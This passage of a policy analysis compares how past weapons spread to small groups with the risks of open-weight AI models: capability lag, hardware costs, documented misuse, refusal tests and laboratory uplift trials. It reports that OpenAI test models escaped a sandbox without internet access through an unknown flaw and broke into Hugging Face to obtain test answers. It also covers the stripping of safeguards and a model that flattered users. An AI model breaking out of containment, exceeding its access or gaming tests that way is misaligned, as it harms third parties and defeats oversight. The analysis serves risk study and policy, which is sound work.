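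| Kalashnikov | Usually hundreds of dollars | Mostly armies | Low | Factories, ammunition | Needs a factory or good workshop | Over 15 years | Probably tens of thousands of deaths a year |
| Bomb manuals | Free or cheap | Some | Moderate | Ingredients | Almost free | Nearly 3 years (al-Qaeda article) | Few deaths traced to them |
| Printed guns | Hundreds of dollars for a printer | Hobbyists | Moderate | Ammunition, some metal parts | Almost free | Over 6 years | Few known deaths in terrorist attacks |
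| Leaked attack software | Free | Very little | Low to moderate | None | Almost free | 3 to 4 weeks | Billions of dollars, no measured rise in deaths |
| Chemical weapons | Millions of dollars for Aum | For some ingredients | High | Some ingredients | Hard | Over 50 years (sarin) | 965 deaths, 1990–2020 |
| Biological weapons | Millions of dollars for Aum | For research | Very high | Dangerous strains | Hard | No mass killing so far | 9 deaths, 1970–2019 |
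| Portable missiles | Thousands of dollars or more | Armies only | Moderate | State factories | Very hard | 6 years (first attempt) | Over 1,000 deaths on civilian aircraft |
| Small drones | Hundreds of dollars | Very high | Low | Few | Easy to buy, harder to make | Under 4 years | Over 600 attacks in Mexico by mid-2023, no full count of deaths |

How quickly small groups adopt a technology seems to depend mainly on how much work they must still do to use it in an attack, as the gap between leaked software and printed guns already suggested. Sarin required the most work of any weapon that a small group has used successfully, and Aum's first deadly attack with it came more than half a century after its discovery in 1938.

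Legitimate demand helps a technology spread to small groups, as it did with dynamite and drones, but it isn't necessary, because a government can give weapons away. Palestinian militants tried to use portable missiles against an Israeli prime minister's plane only six years after the missiles appeared. Price matters less than its place on Cronin's list suggests. Aum could afford almost anything and still failed to make effective biological weapons, while the Orsini bomb was cheap and hardly spread.

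How quickly a technology reached small groups doesn't explain how many people it has killed. The Kalashnikov was among the slowest to reach them and has killed by far the most people, while attack software was the fastest and has no measured deaths. The deadliness of a single attack doesn't explain the totals either. Portable missiles killed an average of more than 15 people per attack on civilian aircraft, far more than guns or bombs, but there were only 65 such attacks in 34 years. Kalashnikovs probably kill as many people every few weeks as all those attacks did. Total deaths depend mostly on the number of attacks, which is highest where organised groups are at war and have large supplies of reusable weapons. Russia after 1905 also fits this pattern.

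Nine cases are too few to separate the factors, particularly because several occur together. Chemical and biological weapons are hard to copy, require a lot of skill and depend on materials that are hard to get. The table therefore can't show which of these three barriers has done the most to keep deaths low, or whether any two would be enough without the third.

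## How do released model weights differ from earlier technologies?

A model's weights are a file, so they are as easy to copy as bomb manuals, gun designs and leaked attack software. But a manual's instructions are fixed, while a model can answer questions its developer never thought of, adapt a plan when something goes wrong and write working software.

Legitimate demand for open-weight models resembles the demand for dynamite. Companies use the models to keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers use them to study how models behave. Governments were reluctant to restrict dynamite because mines and railways relied on it, and open-weight models also have powerful defenders. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Scott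 Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

### Copying, recall and monitoring

A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company brought back the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, though many of these downloads are probably automated or repeated.

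The developer of an open-weight model also can't check users' identities or notice a suspicious series of questions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but only people who choose to install it will benefit. Someone misusing the model has every reason to keep the old version. Several employees of Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, helped write the paper, and the company has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

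People with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and others can then download the altered version. The developer's best chance to limit what the model can do is therefore before release. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI measured how well its latest model could write programs that exploit security flaws, and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights.

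### The leading models and the hardware they need

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a broad set of tests and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable open-weight model at the start of December 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had published its weights on 4 November. The strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, it scored higher on one widely used index than OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra and models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi and DeepSeek.

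Anyone can download these models, but the largest are expensive to run. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in the fast memory of specialised processors called accelerators. Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which take up about 1.4 terabytes.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run K3. *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts their cost at 25.6 million yuan, or about $3.6 million. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese blogger 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates that the hardware would cost about 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home's supply.

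A small group could manage with much less. The Belgian research centre imec ran K3 on a single server with eight newer accelerators, as described in *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026). The server handled 16 sessions at once but was about eight times slower than the closed coding tool imec compared it with. Featherless, which sells access to hosted models and so has an interest in making ownership look expensive, puts the cost of K3's hardware at $740,000.

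| Model | Released | Parameters | Accelerators | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 8 | $110,000 or more |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 16 | $530,000 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 753 billion | 8 | $270,000 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 8 to 64 | $740,000 to $3.6 million |

The prices for DeepSeek and GLM come from the same Chinese news article, converted at about seven yuan to the dollar.

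The best open-weight models have become more expensive to run because they are much larger. K3 has four times as many parameters as DeepSeek V3, which came out a year and a half earlier. But the cost of running a model of any given ability has fallen quickly. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before, according to a summary in its *Open-weight models*. There seems to be no newer estimate. Small models still lag well behind the leaders. In imec's test, a model that fits on one accelerator solved about a third of 64 programming tasks, while the leading closed model solved 40.

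Attackers can rent the hardware instead of buying it, or pay a hosting company for each request. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how far models could get in a long simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with two closed models from Anthropic. Renting brings back some monitoring, since a hosting company can log requests just as the developer of a closed model can. A company that rents out only the hardware usually sees much less.

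### Running a model and improving it

When OpenAI planned in 2016 to share its work openly, Alexander and others objected because they expected AI to consist of clever algorithms, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading developer. Instead, training the best models takes enormous amounts of computation, and Alexander now thinks that people with open weights can use them but not improve on them.

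A rough calculation shows how big the obstacle is. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. Suppose a group owned the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running K3, and got about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second from each:

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (64 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 9 × 10⁷ seconds, or nearly three years

By then the model would be badly out of date. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 11 times higher, so the same machines would need more than 30 years.

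A rich group could rent more machines for a shorter time. The usual figure for the cost of training DeepSeek V3 is only $5.57 million, excluding staff, earlier research and failed experiments. Aum Shinrikyo could probably have afforded that amount, but the full cost was higher, and V3 is now two years old.

Alexander's claim is slightly too strong, because users can train a published model further without starting again. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more of this additional training, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot had far more computing power than a small group would, but it was trying to improve the model across hundreds of kinds of task. Making a model better at one narrow task takes much less computing power.

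A small group that wants a substantially better model has to wait for one of a few large companies to publish it, much as rebels depended on state factories for new rifles like the Kalashnikov. By contrast, hobbyists developed the 3D-printed Liberator pistol into the FGC-9, and criminals improved the Mirai malware's code within weeks.

### Knowledge without materials

A model can supply knowledge, plans and software, but not an explosive, a pathogen or a gun. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model adds most to skill and knowledge and may save some time and money, but it can't provide a laboratory.

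A model could have given the virologist who ran Aum's biological programme some of the knowledge of bacteria he lacked, but other obstacles would have remained. The model could not have provided a dangerous strain, and Asahara might have ignored its advice, as he ignored much else.

Controls on materials therefore still work against an attacker who has a model. They may become more important if models make expertise easier to get, because the material may then be the main thing the attacker lacks. The historical cases can't show whether these controls would be enough on their own.

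Controls on materials also depend partly on buyers not knowing how to get round them. Breivik got round the checks on the main ingredient of his bomb with a plausible story about a farm. A model could help other people invent such stories, which would make sellers' checks less effective.

Most cyberattacks require no hard-to-get materials that would still hold back an attacker who has a model. The targets are already connected to the internet, the weapon is software, and the attacker needs only a computer. These attacks can also be cheap to produce. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026, produced working attacks on the Firefox browser using about $1,000 of computing power for each.

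Some obstacles remain even in cyberattacks. A well-defended company has staff trying to stop intruders, which the AI Security Institute's simulated networks lacked. Criminals also have to collect their money without getting caught, and WannaCry's creators collected very little. But these obstacles depend on defenders and police, whereas a shortage of uranium or anthrax stops an attacker whether or not anyone notices the attempt.

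### Measuring the capability lag

To measure the capability lag, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and looks up when a publicly available closed model first did as well:

lag = date of measurement − date when a closed model first reached that score

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the closed models. It had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. It had a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score among closed models, 368.

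A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Published estimates may therefore differ partly because people measured at different times.

Other researchers have used different tests. The AI Security Institute compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on its simulated networks, which require many steps in a row. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report the result of a separate Epoch AI index for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measures progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts.

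| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 |

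Less precise estimates are similar. A November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report put the lag at under a year, and in August 2026 Alexander put it at about six months.

The short lags on general ability probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

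The lag also varies by field. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But British and American government researchers tested its cyberattack skills that month, and it scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap may be smaller in biology. Zhang cites an OpenAI test of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge on which gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model.

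It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. The AI Security Institute found that it had narrowed from between six and ten months in most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly. The lag also varies a lot between releases. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Ergo was 175 days behind at its release.

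Mozilla's figures show what a lag of this length means in practice. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months gives:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models. Mozilla also finds that the length of task open-weight models can complete is doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is risky because small errors in either rate would change the date a great deal, and open-weight developers may find it harder to keep up that pace once there are no better closed models to follow.

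### How much warning does the lag give?

Dynamite went on sale 12 years before the first sustained bombing campaign, so defenders had far more time to prepare than they would under any of these lags. But nobody used those years to study what bombers could do with it. Nobel sold dynamite as widely as possible from the start, and no government had a more advanced explosive it could study to learn what attackers would have next.

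The capability lag gives defenders a warning before the weights are public. For a few months, the new ability exists only on closed developers' servers. During that time, governments can test it, the developer can see how people try to misuse it, and defenders can use it to find their own weaknesses. This works only if the developer tells others what the model can do. The Soviet Union had the Kalashnikov to itself for years but kept it secret, so other countries had no chance to prepare.

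Anthropic tried to use the lag in this way in April 2026. It had built Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at attacking software, and at first gave access only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3, an open model from a rival developer, arrived about four months after Mythos. The paper, written by Anthropic researchers, describes it as similarly capable of building complete attacks. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in stressing the danger of a rival's open one. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos, with a score of 160 against 165, which suggests that the defenders still had a little of their head start left.

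A few months is enough to find many software flaws but not necessarily to fix them. Many organisations had not installed the patch against WannaCry two months after its release. Preparing defences against biological or chemical attacks would usually take longer. The European Union restricted the ingredients of homemade explosives in 2014 and was still tightening the rules seven years later.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones would fall to zero if a leading developer published the weights of its best model. A thief could do the same by stealing the weights and posting them online, as the Shadow Brokers did with EternalBlue. Open-weight developers can also reduce the lag through distillation, training their models on the answers of closed ones, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

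How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on access to computing power. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so the lag would probably shrink if they could get more chips, which American export controls are partly meant to prevent. It would also shrink if progress at the closed developers slowed.

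The measured lag can shrink without defenders getting less warning. Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, so if a company gives defenders private access for three months before public release, the figure excludes those months.

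## What harm have open-weight models enabled so far?

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is the production of fake images of child sexual abuse, though public debate is mostly about weapons and hacking. Much of the evidence on weapons and hacking comes from tests of what a model could help someone do. A good test can measure how much a model helps, but not how many people would try to use it for these purposes.

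### Synthetic child abuse imagery

In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Offenders soon used altered versions to make sexual images of children. In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such material removed from the internet, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material.

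AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, some of them showing real children, took about a year to appear, while printed guns took more than six years to appear in a terrorist attack. Making the images takes little skill and no materials. Open weights also let offenders make any number of them on their own computers without a company seeing the requests.

The foundation found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Video models improved a great deal over that time, so the number of offenders may not have risen as steeply.

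People have misused closed models in a similar way. From late December 2025, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to sexualise photographs of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of these images would not meet the foundation's definition of abuse material, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Grok's owner restricted the feature in January after regulators in several countries intervened, whereas Stability AI cannot restrict copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

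### Cybercrime

The most detailed accounts of hackers using AI involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, work that would normally take a team. In November it reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. We know about these attacks because Anthropic could read the attackers' requests. The developer of an open-weight model has no such record when a criminal runs it privately, so the published cases probably understate how much criminals use open-weight models.

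Some attacks with open-weight models leave traces. In July 2025 Ukrainian officials found a malicious program that they linked, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. It sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands for finding and copying files on an infected computer. The model added little, because the hackers could have written those commands themselves and put them in the program beforehand.

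A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware powered by AI. The program used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI had just released. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built, and it had harmed nobody.

Criminals have plenty of open-weight models to choose from. In July 2026 the model-sharing website Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The site later took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. Researchers and hobbyists also download models without safeguards, and many of these models are small or out of date. The figure of 6,500, like the number of downloads, measures access and is little evidence of crime.

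### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face was also the victim of the best-known AI cyberattack of 2026, which people sometimes mention as a warning about open-weight models. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company said that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and moved between several internal clusters over a weekend. The agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. At that point it did not know whether the attacker had used a closed or an open-weight model.

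Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own closed models were responsible. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw in software there and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The attack involved no criminals or terrorists and no open-weight model.

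Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the attack. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first sent the logs to closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

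The incident is therefore evidence that open-weight models help defenders, not that criminals misuse them. It does bear on what future open-weight models might do. Hugging Face, unlike the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, had a security team, but the models got in before the team detected the attack and shut it down. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one with the skills of GPT-5.6 Sol should arrive by about February 2027. Matching the unreleased prototype, which was more capable, would probably take longer.

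### Attacks planned with chatbots

The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of terrorist attacks, plots and other mass violence in which someone used AI for practical help. According to its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the list has more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. AI played some part in the attacks that caused these deaths, but the total doesn't show how many of the victims would have lived if the attacker had used a search engine instead.

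| Case | Model | Open or closed | What the user got from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle intruder, 2021 | Replika | Closed | Encouragement |
| Las Vegas truck explosion, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Closed | Answers about explosives |
| Attempted attack on Israeli police, March 2025 | ChatGPT | Closed | Advice on carrying out an attack |
| Alleged bomb plot in Paris | ChatGPT | Closed | Information about bombs, according to investigators |
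| Boko Haram, Nigeria | Several chatbots | Mostly closed | Advice on weapons, tactics and security |

The Windsor case had the least to do with technical knowledge. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 569* describes how a Replika chatbot urged Jaswant Singh Chail to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail climbed the walls of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day with a loaded crossbow, and the police caught him before he reached the Queen. GNET, a research network on extremism, calls it the only confirmed case in which a chatbot helped radicalise someone towards political violence.

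The more recent attackers mostly wanted information. In Las Vegas a soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel and killed only himself. In Israel prosecutors charged a 16-year-old who had consulted ChatGPT before trying to attack officers at a police station, according to news reports in the AI Incident Database. The Paris case is less certain because the suspect denies planning an attack and says he was only curious, according to the database's *Incident 1625*.

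GNET also lists a bombing at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a foiled plot in Singapore and a stabbing at a school in Finland. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the 16-year-old Finnish attacker allegedly used a chatbot to write a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls. A stabbing takes little technical knowledge, so the chatbot probably added little to the harm, unless it made the attacker more determined.

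The best evidence about an organised group comes from researcher Antonia Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of its main factions used AI to help with weapons, plan attacks, avoid detection and review missions afterwards. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. One told Juelich, "We used it a lot," according to ADF Magazine. Juelich found that the factions had specialist AI units and trained members to use AI.

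The former members interviewed for the study described much more use of AI models than most experts had expected. They had left by the end of 2024, so the models they described were much weaker than today's. But the study relies on their memories, and it doesn't show that attacks became more frequent or deadlier. Boko Haram was already killing thousands of people a year in the mid-2010s, well before ChatGPT existed.

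The chatbots Meta AI and DeepSeek are hard to classify as open or closed. Their developers had published the weights of similar models, but the fighters seem to have used the developers' own apps, so they didn't need to run a model themselves and the companies could have seen their questions. None of the attackers described here is known to have run an open-weight model on his own computer.

Convenience probably explains this. Supporters of extremist groups have shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to researchers quoted by the German broadcaster DW, although they could have used a closed model's open-weight alternatives for free. Some of them would probably switch if closed models refused more of their requests, so open-weight models could later meet the demand seen in today's cases.

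The police should also have a better chance of stopping an attacker who uses a closed model, but only if the developer tells them what it sees. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over messages about gun violence and decided not to tell the police. The following February that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

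Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model further to be as good as possible at harmful biology and hacking tasks. The company gave it tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web, and trained it on hacking competition problems that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

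This was a better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions, because a published model's safeguards don't last. The researchers then compared the altered models with existing open and closed ones. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. In both biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its rules require extra safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss increased what was possible in biology slightly at most. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

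OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer because it was deciding whether to release its own product. The comparison with other open-weight models also measures only the risk each release adds, which can stay small every time while the total grows.

The result on hacking is out of date for newer open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, so the best of them matched closed models from between December 2025 and March 2026, which were far better at hacking than o3. OpenAI first rated one of its own models "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, within that period. On that comparison, open-weight models had roughly reached the "High" level, which o3 and gpt-oss fell short of, although AISI and OpenAI used different tests.

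The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* noted that two closed models had made unusually large gains in April, and that it was not yet clear whether open-weight models would match them. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to one of those closed models, Claude Mythos Preview.

In biology the change is harder to measure. OpenAI began treating its best closed models as "High" in biology in July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, but no one has published a test that repeats OpenAI's extra training on the strongest of them.

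### Tests of whether models refuse

Tech Against Terrorism tested whether models would help a terrorist who simply asked. It sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request was a question in English with no follow-up, and together the requests covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Responses judged more useful than a web search | About a third |
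| Full refusals | 57% |
| Refusals followed by the answer anyway | 15% |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by two models without safeguards | 89% and 100% |

If full refusals never help, about three-quarters of the other 43 percent of responses gave some help. The models refused roughly 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting guns.

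Whether a model was open or closed did not predict how well its original safeguards worked. The safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But anyone can download Falcon3 and remove its safeguards, so its score applies only to the version its developer released.

The figure of a third comes from a benchmark that graded written answers, and nobody tried to carry out an attack with them. An answer can contain more than a web search would find and still not remove the obstacle that was stopping an attacker. The figure also covers subjects as different as explosives and knives, and more useful advice about knives would hardly matter because attackers already know how to use them. The organisation offers to help developers with this kind of testing, which gives it some interest in finding a problem. However, a real attacker could rephrase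 a question or ask again, so the test may understate how often models would help.

CCDH and CNN ran a similar test on ten popular chatbots, posing as 13-year-old boys who were planning violence. Eight helped in more than half of their responses, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). Most of these were closed models. For simple requests like these, an open-weight model adds little beyond privacy, because closed models often answer them too.

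### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers have to watch people work in a laboratory to find out whether AI can replace the tacit knowledge that has kept most groups from making biological weapons. The tests described so far can't show this.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports such a trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material.

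| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole process | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the process, so there was no sign that AI helped people finish. The group with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks. None of those differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. The researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a margin of error from 0.74 to 2.62.

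The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if AI roughly tripled the completion rate. The result for growing cells also counts somewhat against the argument from tacit knowledge, which holds that people can't learn this kind of hands-on work from text.

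AI helped much more with biology tasks done on paper or a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices on eight sets of questions and computer exercises, some of which took many hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could have.

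The gap between the two studies fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that information is only part of what a weapons programme needs. It counts against Brent and McKelvey's claim that tacit knowledge is no longer much of a barrier, at least for the models in the trial. But those models are well over a year old, and the best open-weight models of December 2026 are much stronger. A model that can watch a user's work through a camera and correct mistakes might also help more than one that mainly answers typed questions.

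### Why experts disagree

People often overstate the terrorist threat from AI, according to Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, the security researchers who argued in May 2026 that chemical weapons are rare because they are hard to make. They accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper, but think it has not given terrorists new abilities. Most of the worst scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody has shown how a chatbot's answer would lead to a new kind of weapon that works.

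Glazzard and colleagues note that terrorists have quickly taken up new ways to communicate, from newspapers to social media, but have mostly stayed with familiar weapons. Governments have been wrong before about the threat of terrorists using new ones. Fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, yet Glazzard and colleagues say that no destructive cyberattack can be confidently attributed to a terrorist organisation, while terrorists have killed people with knives and vehicles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that the effects of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

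In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) note that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a large cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI help as a credible concern. They examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and make nine predictions about how it might happen.

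Glazzard and colleagues mainly look at what terrorists have done, while the developers and institutes that worry Casper and Kamachee look at what models can do in tests. Juelich, a co-author of the *Pre-mortem*, published the Boko Haram study in July, after the May article. The study weakens the claim that terrorists have made only limited use of AI, but it doesn't contradict the claim that AI mostly saves them time, because the fighters used it for kinds of attack they already knew.

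They are also thinking about different attacks. AI could leave the typical attack unchanged, as Glazzard and colleagues expect, and still raise the risk of the rare, large attacks that cause half of all deaths from terrorism. The laboratory trial can't show whether it does, because it tested novices and a terrorist group could look for a few people with some training. Nobody has published a comparable trial with such people.

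### How much does the lack of attacks show?

No open-weight model is publicly known to have helped someone kill large numbers of people with a biological or chemical weapon. This is reassuring about weak models that have been available for years, but we can infer much less from it about the strongest models, because they are so new.

Suppose that a model led to major attacks at an average rate of λ a year, and that each attack was independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in the first t years would be:

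P(no attacks) = e^(−λt)

At a rate of one major attack a year, which would be a disaster by any historical standard, the chances of having seen none by early December 2026 would be:

| Model | Months since release | Chance of no major attack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 | About 4 | 72% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 | 92% |

A month without an attack is almost no evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the 16 months since gpt-oss came out are more informative. If gpt-oss had been causing a major attack every three months on average, the chance of seeing none by now would be about 0.5 percent, so we can rule out a rate that high.

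Even these figures make the quiet period look more informative than it is, because they are based on the assumption that attacks can begin on the day of release. An attacker first has to decide to use the model, get materials and prepare. These steps should take much less time for a cyberattack, so a year without serious attacks using GLM-5.3 would be fairly good evidence that defenders were coping.

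Failed attacks would give earlier evidence than successful ones, but they are easy to miss. Nobody outside Aum Shinrikyo noticed its first biological attacks in 1990, and a group that tried and failed to mount an attack with an open-weight model today could also go unnoticed.

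## Which past responses could work for model weights?

Governments responded to earlier weapons by licensing makers and sellers, controlling ingredients, restricting exports, buying weapons back and policing attackers. All except buybacks have a rough equivalent for AI models. Most of the equivalents have to work before a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

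| Past response | Nearest equivalent | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing makers and sellers | Testing and staged release before publication | After publication anyone can supply copies |
| Controls on bomb ingredients | Screening of DNA orders, limits on AI chips | Most cyberattacks need no scarce material |
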